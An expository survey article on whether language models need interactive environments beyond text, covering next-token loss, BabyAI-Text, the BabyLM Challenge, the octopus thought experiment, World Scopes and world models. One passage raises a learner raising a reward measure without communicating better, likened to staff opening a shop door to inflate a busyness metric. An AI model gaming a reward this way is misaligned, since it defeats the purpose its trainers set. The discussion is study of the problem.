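# Interactive environments as a source of learning experience for language models

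## Passive text and interactive environments

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Developers train large ones by having a neural network repeatedly predict the next piece of an existing text, and the models get most of their knowledge of grammar and the world this way. Some researchers object that a model trained like this has never acted, asked questions or been corrected, and has nothing outside the text to check its words against. They propose training in interactive environments, which are systems that change in response to what the learner does. Others hold that text is enough to master a language, and a third group would train on text first and then add practice in environments.

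### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the first five words of "the cup is on the table", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. If "table" receives a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. It would be about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and about 4.61 at 0.01. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "table" slightly more probable in that position. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this across a very large body of text. Developers often follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks.

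*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states the pretraining objective in general form. Pretraining looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of −log p_θ(x_{k+1} | x_1, …, x_k), where x_{k+1} is the token that actually came next. The paper also shows that a model able to represent any function would reach the lowest possible average by reproducing the frequencies in the data. If "table" follows "the cup is on the" in a quarter of cases, the ideal prediction is 0.25. The loss is then 1.39 whenever "table" comes next, but any other probability would raise the average loss. Predictions are scored only against what people wrote, without reference to any actual cup. Much of the disagreement among the three camps is about how much a model must still learn about cups to predict well.

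The model's guess has no effect on what it reads next. Even if it had favoured "shelf", the text would still have continued with "table" and whatever the writer put after that. Text-only training here means learning from text that the model's guesses cannot change. Passive data is broader and covers any record in words, images or video that the learner observes and cannot affect. A film of a hand lifting a cup is passive data, even though it shows an action, because the learner does not control the hand.

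### The same cup in an environment

The same cup can be placed in a small simulated room. The state is the complete description of the room at one moment. At first, the cup is on the table and the learner's hand is empty. The learner has two commands, "pick up" and "drop", and the goal "pick up the cup". If it tries "drop" first, the rules of the room leave the state unchanged because its hand is empty, and the environment returns an observation ("your hand is empty") and a reward of 0. If it then tries "pick up", its action changes the state and makes the sentence "the cup is on the table" false. The environment returns the observation "you are holding the cup" and a reward of 1.

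Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, set up a world of this kind called BabyAI-Text. An agent moves around a grid and handles objects with six text commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Three functions define such a world:

- The transition function takes a state and an action and gives the next state.
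- The observation function takes a state and gives the text that the agent reads.
- The reward function takes a state, an action and a goal and gives a number.

State and observation are defined separately because the agent perceives only part of its surroundings. A cup behind a closed door is part of the state but not the observation. The reward in BabyAI-Text is also sparse, so most steps bring no reward and the agent has to learn which earlier actions mattered. It does this through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely.

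The learner's interaction history is the sequence of its actions and what followed each one, here a useless "drop" and then a successful "pick up". Two models that read the same corpus get the same data, whereas their data in the same room differs as soon as they choose different actions. A model can also, in principle, choose an action because it does not know what will happen.

An external resource is anything outside the model's parameters that it can consult or act on, such as a person, a tool, a database or a simulated world. This category is broader than environments. A model can query an encyclopaedia without changing it, whereas lifting a cup in an environment changes the situation for every later action.

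An environment is controllable if the experimenter can set its contents, rules, difficulty and starting state, reset them, and vary them one at a time. For example, the experimenter can put the cup back on the table a thousand times, or add a second cup and change nothing else. Carta and colleagues built their own world partly because some of their comparisons needed precise control over how the program generates each room, which they found text environments usually do not offer. The open internet and a human conversation partner are interactive but not controllable. An experimenter can also control a corpus by editing it line by line, so a fair test of interaction has to compare it with passive data chosen with equal care.

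### Four things an environment may add

Proposals for interactive training tend to combine several changes. A robot in a simulated kitchen, taking orders from a person, differs from a text-trained model in at least four ways.

- **Perception** is input from the things that words are about, such as a picture of the cup.
- **Action** is the power to change what happens next, as in lifting the cup.
- **Feedback** is a signal about how well the learner did, for instance a reward or a correction.
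- **A partner** is someone who uses language with the learner, who can ask for the cup, fail to understand, answer a question or adjust to what the learner knows.

Perception, action, feedback and conversation can each occur without the others. Video supplies only perception. BabyAI-Text supplies action and feedback, but the model perceives its surroundings only through written descriptions, and nobody talks back to it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of fine-tuning chatbots, supplies feedback with almost no environment. The model produces text, and a second model trained on people's judgements scores it. As Carta and colleagues point out, the "next state" is the previous text with one more token on the end, so nothing outside the model determines the result of its action.

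The same separation helps clarify "grounding", the connection between words and what they are about, through perception, action or shared use. Carta and colleagues distinguish direct grounding, which links a name like "cup" to a recurring pattern in vision or another sense, from functional grounding, in which a system's use of symbols lets it model, predict and control what happens around it. A labelled photograph could provide direct grounding, but functional grounding depends on how things change, and it is still an open question whether a learner must cause those changes itself or can learn them by watching.

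If a model improves after time in the simulated kitchen, any of the four could be the cause, so later sections group experiments by which ones they vary.

### Formal and functional competence

It also matters which abilities improve with practice. A model that has practised lifting cups may lift them more reliably without getting any better at English. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) divides linguistic competence into two kinds, which makes it easier to ask what has improved.

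Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and regularities of a language. An English speaker with this knowledge can tell that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, uses "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the noun just before the verb is singular, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" although "a days" is wrong. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on capacities that are not specific to language, and Mahowald and colleagues concentrate on four: formal reasoning (logic, mathematics, planning a solution to a new problem), world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning about what a speaker intends. Despite its name, formal reasoning is part of functional competence.

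Mahowald and colleagues treat the meanings of words, and the way they combine into the meaning of a sentence, as formal. They treat general conceptual knowledge, which a person could also apply to a picture with no words in it, as functional. Understanding the sentence "the cup is on the table" is therefore mostly formal, while expecting coffee in the cup to spill when somebody tips the table is functional.

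The evidence for this distinction comes from the human brain. The regions that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when the same people do arithmetic or follow a computer program, and some patients who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. Language models may not be organised the same way. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether they are, but the distinction is useful for sorting tests either way.

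Mahowald and colleagues warn that developers often improve functional skills by fine-tuning on the task being tested, so a higher score may reflect practice on that task. This warning applies to every experiment with environments. Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those used in training, is stronger evidence.

### The tests

Four tests recur in this literature. In each, researchers give the model text and record its probabilities or answers, so the tests work on any model, whether it learned from books, photographs or a simulated room.

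**BLiMP** (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The pairs are generated from templates and come in 67 sets of 1,000, covering twelve grammatical phenomena. The model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, meaning that the token losses described above have a lower sum for that sentence. Random guessing scores 50%. Some of the sentences are silly ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally silly, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. When people did the task, individuals agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time and the majority vote agreed 96.4% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

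**Invented-word inflection** is also a test of formal competence. It descends from the "wug test", which the psycholinguist Jean Berko devised for children in 1958. Because the word is new, the learner cannot have memorised its forms. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) used the frame "They veed all the time. In fact, they ___ just yesterday", which people completed with "veeded", "ved" or "vode". In a companion task from *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), the model turns adjectives into nouns, so the invented "cormasive" may become "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". Some versions of these tests correlate the model's probability for each form with the share of people who prefer it. A high score on those versions means that the model's preferences are spread across the forms as people's are,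 not that it found the one right form.

**Entity tracking** is part of keeping track of a situation, which belongs to functional competence. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the box version of the task, in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve operations on them. In an example from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the peach starts in Box 1 and the apple in Box 0. Somebody puts the watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. The model must then complete "Box 1 contains the" with the peach, the watch and the apple. A model can answer correctly by copying the opening description if no operation affects the box it is asked about, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and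 Toshniwal, 2024) reports scores separately by the number of operations that affect that box.

The boxes resemble the room with the cup, with states, actions and rules, except that the model only reads about them. One criticism of the test, made in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), is that shuffling objects among numbered boxes is unlike the implicit updating people do when they follow a story. A correct answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. The model might update every box after each operation, or it might wait for the question and then gather the relevant earlier mentions. Tang and colleagues found evidence of the second method when they examined the internals of models that did well.

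*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on eleven domains, from social relations to the properties of materials. In one item, the piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns either left or right. A model should assign a higher probability to "The piano is right of Ali" after the left turn, and to "The piano is left of Ali" after the right turn. Each sentence is plausible in one context and implausible in the other, so a model can't succeed merely by preferring the sentence that is more common in print, as it could with "the fox chased the rabbit" and its reverse.

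### The BabyLM Challenge

Scores on these tests are hard to interpret if one model has read a thousand times more than another. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes much of that difficulty by limiting how much text a model may learn from. Mahowald and colleagues note that its upper limit of 100 million words is in the range that researchers think a ten-year-old has heard. The organisers supply a corpus of transcribed speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, everyday dialogue and simple encyclopaedia articles, but entrants may substitute their own text within the limit.

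Until 2025, teams could train on the same text as many times as they liked. In *BabyLM Turns 3*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) then limited training to roughly ten passes over the text. They reasoned that children don't hear every sentence dozens or hundreds of times, and they wanted to reduce the advantage of groups with more computing power. Teams must also submit copies of the model saved at set points during training, so that researchers can compare how models learn as well as their final results.

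| Track | Editions | Limit on training words | Cap on total exposure (since 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | since 2023 | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Strict-Small | since 2023 | 10 million | 100 million |
| Multimodal (text and images) | 2024–2025 | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Interaction | 2025 | 100 million, including the teacher's text | 1 billion, including the student's own output |
| Multilingual (English, Dutch, Chinese) | 2026 | 100 million in total | 1 billion |

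Two of the tracks add some of the four ingredients. The Multimodal track adds perception without action. The Interaction track adds feedback and a partner. In it, a small student model learns with the help of a larger teacher model, which may score the student's sentences, correct them or write new text in reply. The student must not have access to the teacher's internal workings or probabilities. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) merged both tracks into Strict and Strict-Small, partly because few teams had entered them. Entrants may still use images and teachers under the same word limits, and a teacher that gives numerical rewards to a Strict entrant may give at most 100 million.

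BLiMP, EWoK and the boxes test have stayed in use throughout these changes. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe a simplified boxes test in which the model picks the true contents from five candidates. They also added the invented-word tasks that year. The list of 2026 tests in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) omits those tasks but still includes comparisons with human reading times and with the ages at which children learn particular words.

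Holding the word limit constant makes it easier to trace a difference between two entries to the way they learned. The limit is less strict than it looks when a teacher is involved, because it counts the teacher's words to the student but not the far larger body of text the teacher learned from. A student's gain may therefore come partly from that text.

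## The case that text training leaves out necessary experience

The BabyLM organisers limit how many words a model may learn from. The first of the three camps has a different complaint, which is that words alone are the wrong material, or at least badly incomplete. Its members rarely set the whole argument out in one place, but the strongest version has four premises:

1. Words get their meaning from the way people use them in situations they share.
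2. Text keeps only traces of those situations.
3. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the traces.
4. The traces are not enough to reconstruct what produced them.

If all four hold, a learner with only text lacks something it needs, either to understand language at all or to learn it efficiently.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, illustrate the first premise with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A walker who sees the word BULL painted on the fence of a large field understands that there is a dangerous animal on the other side. The word alone doesn't convey the danger or the location, so the walker works them out from the fence, the field and a guess about why anyone would paint the word there. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) generalises the point, describing experience as the history of someone's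 interactions with the world and adding that people make meaning together in an environment where others also live and act. Grounded cognition, a theory in psychology, supports this view. According to OECS, an encyclopaedia of cognitive science, the theory holds that people represent concepts partly by simulating the states of their senses and muscles.

Text leaves out much of this because people see and hear much the same things, so writers assume that readers already know them. Bisk and colleagues call the result reporting bias. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, add that a model can learn about anything outside a text only through its effect on which words appear near each other. For example, "salmon" and "cod" both occur near "swim", "water" and "dinner", but "cod" occurs more often near "chips" and less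 often near "river". A model can learn from this that the two words are similar, and roughly how they differ, without any experience of fish.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the least defended. Beuls and Van Eecke say only that the distribution of objects and events "might well be unlearnable" from the distribution of words. But a model rewarded only for matching traces might still match them best by learning what produced them.

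The strong version of this conclusion is that a learner without experience outside text cannot acquire meaning at all, and the weak version is that it can, but more slowly and less reliably. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, defend the strong version as a matter of principle. Bisk and colleagues often sound equally strict, though much of their evidence concerns slowing progress. Most of Beuls and Van Eecke's complaints fit the weak version. Researchers can test the weak version by measuring how many words a learner needs and how often it errs, but a good test score does not refute a defender of the strong version who denies that the score reflects meaning.

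### The octopus

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds in the air. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use it to communicate. The intent usually concerns something outside language. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. A text corpus contains expressions but not intents, so they conclude that a model cannot learn the pairing from any amount of text.

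Their thought experiment is meant to illustrate this. A and B, two English speakers, are alone on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages over an undersea cable. An octopus called O taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and very good at finding statistical patterns, but it starts with no English and can never see the islands. After listening for a long time, it can accurately predict how B will answer A. It also notices which words occur in similar contexts, so it can treat "coconut" rather like "mango".

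Eventually O becomes lonely, cuts the cable and begins to answer A in B's place. Everyday chat goes well because O has heard many such exchanges and can imitate B's replies. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the device even if it had the materials. It replies that the idea is good, as B used to when A described similar projects. A may well accept this reply, but only because A reads meaning into it.

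Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O has no stock reply that fits. Bender and Koller argue that O would fail, because helping A requires a mapping from words to things and some inventiveness. They gave a prompt about a bear to GPT-2, a text-trained model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its continuations were useless as advice.

The catapult example shows that ordinary conversation is a poor test of understanding, because a fluent reply can satisfy a reader who does the interpreting. The bear example is less convincing. O has overheard only two people, whereas a language model has read millions of descriptions of bears, sticks and improvised weapons. A asks for advice in words, and a learner could conceivably assemble good advice from other people's words without ever having held a stick. The story does not settle whether it can, which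 is an empirical question. Some philosophers also deny that a speaker needs contact with coconuts to refer to them.

Once O has cut the cable at the end of the story, it can talk with A and affect what A says next, but it still does not know what a coconut is. On this account, interactive training with a partner who communicates only through text would not be enough for a model to learn meaning. Bender and Koller do allow that a system might learn some meaning if its text came with other data that represented what speakers were talking about.

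### The five World Scopes

Bisk and colleagues sort the possible sources of a learner's experience into five levels, which they call World Scopes. They show what each level adds by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

| World Scope | What the learner has | What it could say about the orange |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A small, curated collection of text | All three words are nouns for things people can hold |
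| 2. Internet | Text from the web, in the limit everything ever written | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3. Perception | Sights, sounds and touch as well | Some of the objects are softer than others, though it may misjudge the force needed to squash them |
| 4. Embodiment | The power to act on things | An orange handles like a baseball, but like a banana it has a peel, deforms and is edible |
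| 5. Social | Dealings with people, whose reactions it can observe | Not part of the example |

"Experience Grounds Language" separates embodiment from perception by the agent's ability to act on the world. It predicts that an agent that had watched endless video would probably fail to say whether a ceramic plate or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown either one to test its guesses. The social level adds the effects of speech on other people. A toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" learns from people's reactions something about the word that a definition such as "undesirable" leaves out. Those reactions vary, since "Don't be a fool!" may be playful to one listener and hurtful to another who once struggled at school.

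"Experience Grounds Language" gives a slogan and a test for each of three levels of experience. For perception, the slogan is that you can't learn language from the radio, and a learner fails the test if it can succeed at its task without perceiving anything. For embodiment, the slogan is that you can't learn language from a television, and a learner fails if someone can list all its possible actions and their consequences. For social interaction, the slogan is that you can't learn language by yourself, and a learner passes only if its goals require cooperation with a human.

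These tests are demanding enough that an agent in BabyAI-Text would not count as embodied, because it has six commands and a finite grid, and a BabyLM student whose teacher is another model would not count as social. The first test is the most useful in practice, because a model that receives pictures may not be using them.

The scheme also assumes that each level contains the one below it, although perception, action and conversation can occur separately. If performance improved between the second level and the fifth, it would be unclear which addition was responsible.

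### Intention reading and pattern finding

Beuls and Van Eecke base their version of the argument on how children appear to learn, using two terms from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Intention reading is working out what a speaker is trying to communicate, with help from pointing, shared attention and the situation. Pattern finding is noticing what different utterances and situations have in common and generalising from it.

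Their example shows the two skills working together. A child hears "bear gone" as a stuffed bear disappears, and guesses that the whole phrase refers to this event. Later the child hears "ball gone" as a ball disappears. By comparing the phrases and events, the child can infer that "bear" refers to the bear, "ball" refers to the ball, and "X gone" means that X has disappeared. When a caregiver then holds out a hand and says "gimme bear", the child already recognises "bear" and can guess that "gimme X" is a request for X. The child guesses what speakers intend, finds patterns in the phrases it has understood this way, and uses those patterns to narrow down later guesses.

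Those guesses are often wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish toddler who heard "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") as the family left day care, and then said it at home whenever leaving the room for a few minutes. The child understood that the phrase was a farewell, but not that it referred to the weekend. Further use corrects such errors, as pairings of form and meaning that help communication grow stronger and those that hinder it change their function or disappear. On this account, even words such as "democracy" and "eternity" ultimately depend on experiences of authority, permanence or boredom.

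A text-trained model does a version of pattern finding, but without access to events or speakers' intentions. Beuls and Van Eecke accept that children acquire language partly through statistical learning, but argue that statistics over text are insufficient by themselves. They trace four defects of large language models to this limitation.

A language model's output is unreliable because the model produces true and false statements by the same process, continuing a text in a way that resembles its training data. That process does not distinguish fact from fantasy. Beuls and Van Eecke remark that one could call all of a model's output hallucinated, although it is remarkably often right.

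Language models may be weak at pragmatic reasoning because it depends on why a speaker said something, which a text corpus does not record. For example, if a colleague mentions that the laboratory door was locked this morning, a listener infers that it usually isn't, because otherwise the remark would have been pointless. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Ruis and colleagues (2023), whom Beuls and Van Eecke cite on the difficulty, tested whether models could tell if an indirect answer meant yes or no. Most types of model scored close to chance, but models with a certain kind of instruction fine-tuning did much better, even though the fine-tuning gave them neither a body nor a scene shared with the speaker.

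**Amount of training data.** GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion. Beuls and Van Eecke cite estimates that a person has encountered about 60 million by the age of five and 200 million by twenty. GPT-3's total is 1,500 times the figure for a twenty-year-old. They call the comparison "virtually meaningless" because children, unlike these models, encounter words in situations. That caution is reasonable, but it also means we can't use the gap to measure how much the situations contribute to learning.

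**Bias.** Models reproduce the stereotypes in their training text, which sometimes includes hate speech. This seems the weakest of the four objections to text itself, because children who learn from conversation also absorb the prejudices of the people around them. Learning from interaction instead of reading would change the source of the bias but would not obviously remove it.

Beuls and Van Eecke concede that their original argument "no longer holds" if a model's input becomes like human sensory and motor experience and a human-like communicative goal supplements text prediction. They see no fundamental obstacle to collecting such input, although no comprehensive collection exists and the technical, ethical and financial difficulties are large.

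They are more doubtful about the goal. A reward for good communication has to be computed from something measurable, and a learner may raise the measure without communicating any better. They compare this to paying shop staff according to how often the front door opens, which indicates how busy the shop is until the staff start opening and closing the door themselves. Real conversations would avoid the problem, but they are too slow and expensive to supply every reward. Realistic simulated conversations might be a compromise.

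### Proposals for training worlds

Several groups had proposed simulated training worlds before most of these arguments appeared. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) outlines a "kindergarten" for machines, in which the system in training, called the Learner, interacts with a Teacher and an Environment. The Teacher is a simple scripted program that sets tasks, answers some questions and gives rewards of 1 or −1. It has a short list of acceptable responses for each task and rewards only an exact match. The Environment, also a simple scripted program, is a grid with walls, water and objects such as apples, which the Learner explores by typing commands.

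The lessons build on one another. The Learner first earns rewards for repeating characters and words, and then for sending commands to the Environment. Next it must notice what the commands do. If it types a correct order to move but a wall blocks the way, it gets no reward. After that it has to generalise. When told to "pick an object", it may try the apple, get no response, and then succeed with the pear. Once it has learned the command "look", it can check what is there first. Later the Teacher gives only a goal, such as finding an apple. Searching at random might take a long time, but a Learner that asks how to find the apple receives directions and gets its reward sooner.

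Mikolov and colleagues wanted a controlled world so that they could guarantee that every task had a solution, arrange tasks to build on earlier ones, and define success exactly. Video input would have made all of this harder. They planned to score each Learner by how many new tasks it completed in a fixed time, which would penalize slow trial and error. A Learner would first learn a small language tied to actions, then move on to reading natural text and pick up more word meanings from large amounts of it.

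They acknowledged that a simulation may exaggerate the importance of whatever its designers include, and that they could not say when a Learner would be ready to interact with real people. They also did not claim that it would learn the way children do. The Learner can act, get feedback and interact with a partner, but it perceives the world only through sentences. They considered this simplification tolerable because language can describe much of what the senses deliver, and a program could turn images into labels.

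In *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, Gauthier and Mordatch (2016) objected to that simplification with an example. An agent carrying a box of eggs asks whether there is a table nearby, hears that there is one to its left and puts the box down on it. The table has a missing leg, and the eggs slide off and break. The agent could have asked about the legs, but it would also have had to ask whether the table was solid or on fire. With an image, the learner has to find out what matters instead of relying on what the author of a description thought relevant. Rendering a three-legged table is also easier for designers than writing a program that describes one well.

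In Gauthier and Mordatch's simplest design, a "parent" agent that already speaks a language shares a world with a "child" agent that does not. The child has a goal unrelated to language, such as reaching a place or moving an object, and the parent helps only when the child asks in words, so the child learns the language as a tool. Gauthier and Mordatch likewise define an agent as understanding language only if it can use it productively to achieve its goals.

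This definition makes progress easy to measure, but it ignores grammar. A child agent that gets its box moved by saying "box table" has succeeded completely. The definition therefore removes Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence, and an experiment scored this way cannot show whether the agent's language improved or only its success at tasks.

Kiela, Bulat and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment*, came closest to the strong claim. They held that a machine needs physical experience for human-level understanding of words, so that the way to teach it "bumping into a wall" is to let it bump into walls. Learning systems of the time needed millions of examples, which would take a robot longer than a human lifetime, so they proposed virtual walls instead. They listed five advantages:

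- The world can become more complex in step with the agents' abilities.
- It can go on becoming more complex for decades, so the research does not run out of challenges.
- Agents learn from people and from one another, which allows quick rounds of improvement.
- People need not supervise every step.
- Researchers can study ethical problems where mistakes cause no immediate physical harm.

They suggested multiplayer video games as the setting, because people would play for fun and teach the machines in passing. They also ranked the kinds of agent that such worlds might contain:

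| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Acts in simple ways with direct access to some or all of the world's true state; need not communicate |
| 1 | Acts without that access; may share knowledge by communicating |
| 2 | Also plans and revises its conclusions; must communicate to share knowledge |
| 3 | Faces a world with chance events and several senses; must also share plans |
| 4 | Balances several goals at once |
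| 5 | Combines all of these in sophisticated long-term strategies, as animals and people do |

In their view, most work in 2016 had not gone beyond Type 1. The ranking shows why a result from a "virtual world" can't be interpreted without a description of that world, since a Type 0 agent might never need language.

### World models in 2026

Developers of large language models start with text. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reverses the order found in nature. Animals first build a world model by acting, and people then attach language to it. In many recent robot systems, the model learns language patterns first, and developers add vision and movement afterwards. Any period of interaction is usually much shorter than the initial training.

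They define a world model as having two parts: a representation of things the agent cannot observe directly, and a rule for how those things change, by themselves and when the agent acts. Suppose someone tells a robot, "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To comply, the robot must estimate where the cup is, how it will behave in the hand, what grip would break it and why the speaker would mind. A child who has handled and broken things knows much of this before learning the word "fragile".

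The evidence for this case comes from five groups of brain functions: navigation, the perception of possible actions, exploration, regulation of the body, and distinguishing self-caused from external events. Navigation gives the clearest support for the idea that thought builds on action. As a rat moves about, cells in its hippocampus and a neighbouring region track its position. The same system responds when rats move a sound towards a target pitch, and researchers have found similar activity in people comparing fictional characters by competence and popularity. The brain may therefore reuse its navigation system to organise abstract ideas.

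When an animal moves, its brain sends the sensory areas a copy of the command or a prediction of what the movement will feel like. The animal can then discount the sensory effects of its own movement. A learner that only watches has no commands of its own to copy.

These findings describe how evolution produced understanding in animals, but they do not show that every other route fails. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space. They also grant that the passive approach is much better defined from an engineering standpoint. Their position in 2026 is close to the weak claim that interaction may give better grounding, particularly for robots that have to work with people. Nobody yet knows which features of biological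 learning are essential.

Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to found a company that develops world models, rules out reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs" (quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). He supported this view with a calculation in an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye sends signals along roughly a million nerve fibres, at about one byte per second per fibre, so two eyes deliver about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in that time. This is comparable to all the text used to pretrain a large model, and a person would take some 400,000 years to read that much text.

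The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), the host objects that language is already highly compressed. A sentence such as "glass breaks when you drop it" summarises many hours of looking, while most of what the eye receives in one second repeats what it received the second before. LeCun has also acknowledged that text is unusually easy to learn from. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he recalls working for years on predicting video and being surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

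The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs also develops world models, defines them differently. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes Li as writing that they learn the structure of space and time: how light falls on a surface, how objects respond to force, or how a garden looks from an angle that no camera has captured. In the same article, LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. A model could meet much of Li's description by watching, but to meet LeCun's it must represent what it does. Yet V-JEPA 2, which Language Log presents as an example of LeCun's approach, is built on video. In Bisk and colleagues' terms, that is learning from television. Video supplies the perception that text lacks, but its use leaves open how much a learner must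 do for itself.

### Predictions that failed

Some members of this camp made testable predictions. Bender and Koller found that GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that any pure language model would fail too. That same year, GPT-3, which was trained only on text, scored 100% on two-digit addition in its developers' tests when given some worked examples in the prompt. Today's chatbots can also handle Bender and Koller's bear example. They readily give sensible advice, such as not to rely on sticks for defense.

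Bisk and colleagues saw diminishing returns from larger models on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Three models with between 1.5 and 17 billion parameters all scored below 68%, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, gained only eight points and missed about a quarter of the items. But GPT-3's developers reported a score of 86.4% when the prompt included a few examples of the task. Bisk and colleagues also said that text-only learners had trouble with a puzzle in which a driver picks a compact parking space because it looked either "big" or "small" enough, and the learner has to choose the adjective. But in 2019, text-only models fine-tuned on other puzzles of this kind had already scored about 90% on a standard set. In the frisbee example, current chatbots choose the paper plate and can explain why, which shows that they can answer the question but not that they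 could throw the plate.

In a January 2022 podcast interview, LeCun gave another example. When someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He thought this was too obvious for any text to explain, and predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. Within about a year, text-trained chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

Two forecasts about the order of training have also failed. Mikolov and colleagues thought it would be pointless, and possibly misleading, to let a machine interact with people before it had mastered basic problems in a controlled world, but chatbots became useful to people without that training. In 2020 Bisk and colleagues judged that existing language representations had very limited use in even the most basic robotic settings, but by 2026, according to Pezzulo and colleagues, developers were building several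 robot-control systems on pretrained language models.

These failures count against premise 4, at least for the kinds of knowledge that the examples were meant to test. Text turned out to contain more about addition, parking spaces and pushed tables than critics of text training expected. Later models' successes are weaker evidence than GPT-3's, because developers now also train models with images, human ratings and reinforcement learning, any of which might have supplied what text left out.

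The objection that language models need too much data has held up better. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3. Developers use that much text because it improves the model, but a model may not need that much to learn a language. To measure how much experience helps, researchers would have to give two learners the same hundred million words and let only one of them also see, act or ask questions.

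## The case that text is enough for linguistic competence

Defenders of text-only training argue that text contains enough to learn from, even though writers leave a great deal out. The people who wrote it had acted in the world, so its statistics reflect some of the structure of their experience, and a model that recovers this structure will predict the next token better. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, notes growing agreement that these systems may be good models of syntax, and argues that the debate worth having is about meaning. In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

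Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, describe text as a low-dimensional projection of the way people use concepts in thought. They compare this to mathematical results showing that a record of a single measurement is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a whole system. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its position and speed, but a record of its positions also reveals its speed, because two successive positions show how fast it is moving. They also cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion would sit.

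These analogies show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from partial data, but they prove nothing about text, because language is much messier than a pendulum.

Opponents of the octopus argument disagree about where it fails. Some reject its account of meaning, some reject its claim that a corpus contains only expressions, and others say that even if this claim is true, a learner might still be able to work out what the expressions mean.

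### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill reject Bender and Koller's account of meaning because, in their view, it rests on an unsupported assumption that words get their meaning from a link to things in the world. They favor conceptual role theory, which holds that a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to other concepts.

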